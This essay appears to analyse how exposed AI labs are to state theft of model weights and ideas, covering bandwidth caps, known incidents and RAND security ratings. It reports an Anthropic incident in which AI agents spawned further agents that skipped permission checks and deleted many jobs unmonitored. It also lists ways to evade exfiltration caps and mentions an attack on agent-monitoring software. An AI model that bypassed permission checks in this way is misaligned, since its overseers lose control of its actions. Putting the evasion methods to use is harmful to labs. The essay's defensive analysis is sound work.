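Speed makes labs easier to breach mainly because security measures slow down research. World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高* reports Rosen as saying that isolating systems, controlling suppliers and limiting employees' access would have a real economic cost. Anthropic's August report contains an example of haste. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions that nobody had revisited caused the agent to start further agents that skipped the permission checks, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic was not monitoring the employee's AI use or the agents, so it found out from the deletion. No outsider was involved, but a spy who got onto that cluster and deleted nothing might also have gone unnoticed. Speed can also help a lab, because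 it can replace a bad system in weeks, while an agency may take years.

Government agencies and AI labs both depend on suppliers, but a lab's suppliers often hold the secret itself, the model weights. Anthropic, for example, offers its general-purpose models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as through its own service. A state that can't get into Anthropic might try one of those three companies instead. They are experienced and have large security teams, so in some respects the weights may be safer with them than at a young lab.

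A state tries harder to breach a more valuable target. Whoever steals a model's weights can run it without the company's safeguards, as Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic* points out. Anthropic expects such theft to become more tempting as it closes easier routes to its models' abilities, for example by checking its customers more strictly. Breaches of agencies whose secrets a state wanted only moderately may therefore understate the danger to a lab.

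Disclosure rules barely change how hard a lab is to breach, but they affect how often the public hears about breaches. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. The European Union's AI Act also requires companies to report serious incidents. But a company can report only the incidents it knows about. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic took until August to find an incident from January, even with a search that few other developers could have carried out. If a list shows more breaches at agencies than at labs, some of the difference may come from disclosure rules.

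### One large file that has to stay in use

Spies mostly take small documents from agencies. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management announced the theft of background records on 21.5 million people, which American officials blamed on China. In 2010 WikiLeaks began publishing about 250,000 diplomatic cables that a soldier had copied from a classified network. According to The Guardian, the cables came to 1.6 gigabytes and fit on a memory stick.

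A thief who gets half of the cables has about half of the secrets, but half of a model's weights are close to useless on their own, because every answer depends on calculations that pass through all the model's layers. Thieves therefore need nearly all of the weights, and defenders can watch for a transfer that large, whereas a single cable is too small to stand out.

On the other hand, a lab can't keep the weights locked away. A spy agency can keep a list of its informants in a safe and open it twice a year, but a lab earns money from a model only while many chips hold the weights in memory and use them to answer questions. The lab can encrypt the copy on disk, but in most systems the chips need the decrypted numbers to calculate with. It also has to send new copies to other data centers whenever it adds capacity.

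Model weights go out of date faster than many government secrets. A stolen fingerprint can identify a spy for life, while a model usually falls behind the best ones within a year or so. A defense that only delays a theft can therefore be very useful to a lab, though an old model may still be dangerous if someone steals it to do harm.

### How long a theft takes under a cap

Plans for SL5 include limits on outgoing data, and Anthropic introduced one in May 2025 as part of a set of measures to protect weights against attackers who don't work for a state.

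The leading American companies don't publish the size of their best models, so DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose weights anybody can download, makes a better example. DeepSeek's technical report from 2024 gives it 671 billion weights, and the company stores most of them in one byte each, which comes to about 671 gigabytes. The table compares it with the diplomatic cables and with an imaginary 50-kilobyte memo that explains a new training method:

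| Cap on outgoing data, per second | DeepSeek-V3 | 250,000 cables | The memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabytes | 1.9 hours | 16 seconds | Instant |
| 1 megabyte | 8 days | 27 minutes | Instant |
| 100 kilobytes | 78 days | 4.4 hours | Half a second |
| 10 kilobytes | 2.1 years | 44 hours | 5 seconds |

A cap on the transfer rate helps only if the company finds the intruder before the copying ends. Mandiant's median detection time for espionage cases, 122 days, would be too slow at 100 kilobytes per second, because a thief could copy the whole model in 78 days. At ten kilobytes per second, copying would take 780 days, so detection after 122 days would be soon enough.

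An attacker has several ways around a cap:

- *Shrink the file.* Storing each weight in half a byte makes the model slightly worse and halves the time. The copy that needed 2.1 years would then take 388 days, and Mandiant's average for intrusions with the BRICKSTORM program was 393.
- *Use many exits.* If the cap applies to each machine separately, an attacker who controls 100 machines can take a different part of the file from each. One hundred times ten kilobytes is a megabyte per second, which brings the theft down to eight days.
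- *Raise the cap.* Somebody has to be able to change the setting, and an attacker can go after that person's account. A limit built into the hardware, as in the draft SL5 standard, is meant to prevent this.
- *Steal a copy that is already moving.* The lab has to let the file through when it sends it to a new data center, and the receiving end may be less careful.

Hiding the theft in ordinary traffic may be the hardest of these methods to stop. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2024 that its models were producing about 100 billion words a day. At six bytes per word, that is 600 gigabytes a day, nearly the size of DeepSeek-V3. If a thief could disguise the weights as one percent of those answers, copying a model of that size would take about 112 days. A company that serves so many customers can't set a low cap for its whole network, so the cap works best on machines that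 don't serve customers, such as those that store a model before its release.

A thief can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, through distillation, which means collecting the model's answers and training a weaker model on them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* counts such an attack as successful if it gathers roughly 10,000 or more conversations and clearly improves the weaker model at risky tasks. At an average of 50 kilobytes each, 10,000 conversations would come to half a gigabyte, less than a third of the size of the diplomatic cables. That is too little data to exceed any bandwidth cap that lets customers use the model.

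Anthropic makes distillation harder by summarizing or paraphrasing some of the model's reasoning. In its tests, other models trained on the altered conversations improved clearly less at coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. The company calls these defenses "not yet highly robust" against anyone deliberately trying to get around them. A distilled model is usually worse than the original, so distillation is a poor substitute for the weights if a state wants the best model.

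### Secrets that fit in a conversation

An algorithmic insight is an idea about how to build or train a model, such as a better way to choose its training data. RAND covered these insights in a separate report from the one on weights. They need different protection because somebody can explain one over lunch, and the most important part may be a single sentence, such as "the approach everyone gave up on works if you make the model larger."

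Neither a cap on outgoing data nor two-person approval for copying the weights protects an idea, because researchers have to know it to do their jobs and still know it when they go home. The lab can tell fewer people, but researchers who don't know what their colleagues have discovered will work more slowly and repeat each other's mistakes. Intelligence agencies accept these drawbacks more readily than companies racing each other do.

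It is also hard to know whether an idea was stolen. If one lab develops a method and a foreign lab starts using it six months later, the foreign lab may have hacked the first lab, hired one of its researchers, picked up a hint from a published paper or had the idea independently. With stolen weights, investigators could at least compare the two models. The public record of stolen ideas is therefore probably even less complete than the record of stolen weights would be.

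A thief who lacks chips and engineers gains less from stealing an idea than from stealing a model's weights, because they would still have to train a model that uses the idea. A state with large AI companies has the chips and engineers, and could apply the idea to every model it trains afterwards.

Breaches of government agencies are a fairly good guide to the risk of a state stealing an AI laboratory's ideas. Like a diplomatic cable, an idea is small, many people need to read it, and it passes through email and chat, which states have often broken into. The breaches are a much weaker guide to the risk of a state stealing model weights, because few of the known ones involved a single file of several hundred gigabytes that the thief had to take whole.

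### What AI companies are known to have lost

Only a few thefts and intrusions at AI companies are public, and the sources for them vary a great deal in quality.

| Incident | What the intruder or thief got | A state's work? | How good is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's messaging system, 2023 | Details of its technology from staff discussions | OpenAI thought not | Good for the intrusion, weak on who did it |
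| Google, 2022–2023 | Thousands of pages on AI chips and data centers | An insider, to benefit China | Very good: a jury convicted him |
| An unnamed company's AI data center | Intellectual property | Unclear | Weak |
| Anthropic's suppliers, 2026 | Use of models, including Mythos Preview | Nothing suggests so | Good, but mostly Anthropic's own account |

*Closing the AI Security Gap* briefly mentions the OpenAI case, and most of what is known about it comes from a July 2024 New York Times story. A hacker got into an internal forum where employees discussed their work, but not into the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023. It did not announce the breach publicly because the hacker had taken no customer information, and it did not tell the FBI because it believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. A spokeswoman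 acknowledged the incident after the story appeared. No outside agency is known to have investigated, so the public has only the company's account of who did it.

The public learned of this intrusion more than a year later, and only because somebody talked to a reporter. If OpenAI's judgment about the hacker was right, somebody with far fewer resources than a state could reach the company's technical discussions in 2023. But this is weak evidence about how secure its model weights were then or are now.

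The Google case is the best documented of the four. Prosecutors said that Linwei Ding, a software engineer, copied text from confidential files into the notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He did this for about a year without Google noticing. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Economic espionage requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government, but the verdict doesn't establish that China directed him. He took designs and plans rather than weights, so a bandwidth cap would hardly have slowed him.

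Gladstone AI, a small American consulting firm, wrote in 2025 that it had learned of an attack on an AI data center run by a leading US technology company, in which somebody stole intellectual property. It did not name the company. Outsiders can't check the story, find out what the thief took or rule out that it describes an incident already on the list, so it is weak evidence of what states can do. It may well be true, since people who knew of such a theft would have good reasons to stay anonymous.

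In the Anthropic case, a few contractors at data-labeling companies used a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, a code that gives access to Anthropic's models. The key worked for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic blocked the access within 90 minutes of finding out, but it found out from an outside tip. Nobody took weights or customer data, but the contractors still got some of what a thief of the weights would want, because they could use a model that Anthropic had kept from the public.

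Weights have leaked from other AI companies, though not to a known state attacker. Meta's first LLaMA model appeared online in 2023, soon after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In early 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. The leaked file was compressed, which would also save a thief time under a cap. Both companies had given the weights to outsiders, so the leaks don't show that anybody broke in.

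There are too few known cases to tell how often states have tried to steal weights, let alone how often they failed. Most of the known losses are ideas or access to a model. This may be because those are easier to take, or because the thieves who took weights were more careful to avoid detection.

### The ratings of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times cited two people familiar with the matter in a report that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions, as Daily Sabah noted. News outlets in several languages repeated the ratings within days, but they all relied on the same two people, so their articles don't make the ratings more certain.

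Rosen, now research director at an AI policy think tank, supported the ratings under her own name, saying that the two companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the labs could do a lot more and that somebody should require them to, according to Gupta. OpenAI told the newspaper that it prioritizes the security of its models and protects them with several layers of defenses, Newsit reports.

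Anthropic reportedly objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This claim appears in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, which retells the Financial Times story on a small technology site. Gupta and Newsit both describe Anthropic's reply but don't mention the objection, so it is best treated as unconfirmed.

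If the objection is accurate, the ratings are less reliable, but not necessarily too low. A reviewer without inside access can miss serious gaps as well as good defenses. In early 2026, someone from METR, an organization that tests AI systems, spent three weeks attacking the software Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. A reviewer who had only read a description of that software might have rated it higher.

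Anthropic had already conceded in its August risk report that neither it nor any other frontier developer was yet secure against sophisticated insiders, or against states with new chains of zero-days. It put these attackers "out of scope" and said its protections were meant to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. This is better evidence about Anthropic than the two anonymous sources provide, because a company knows its own systems and has little reason to make them sound weak. It is weaker evidence about other developers, because Anthropic can't see inside OpenAI's network, just as RAND reportedly couldn't see inside Anthropic's.

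"Out of scope" means that Anthropic doesn't promise to stop these attackers, though they might still fail to get in. The report lists ten protections for the weights, including the bandwidth cap, two-person approval for access, and a rule that only approved programs may run. Any of these might stop a state operation that went badly. Anthropic blacked out caveats to six of the ten in the public version without revealing which six, so outsiders can't judge how complete the protections are.

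### A rating is a forecast

A rating is a forecast of what attackers could do, so it avoids the worst gaps in the public record, which are the breaches that victims didn't notice or didn't announce. It can also cover a defense that nobody has attacked yet.

But the forecast could be wrong, and nobody has tested these levels against real state operations. Testing them would require comparing how companies at SL3 and SL4 fared against attackers of the same strength, and we don't have the complete list of attacks needed to do that.

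A single rating for a whole company also hides differences between labs and within them. If SL3 required 20 measures, a lab that lacked one minor measure and a lab that lacked ten would both be reported as below SL3. A lab could also protect its weights very well and its office network badly, and its rating would then depend on which of the two the reviewers considered more important.

A low security rating makes a clean record less impressive. If a lab's own security staff say they aren't prepared for a top-tier state, the lack of a known theft is more likely to mean that no such state has made a serious attempt, or that one succeeded unnoticed. We can't learn which from a breach at an agency, because it concerns another organization's defenses. Reviewers who can search the lab's logs and inspect its machines might find traces of an old intrusion while they grade the defenses.
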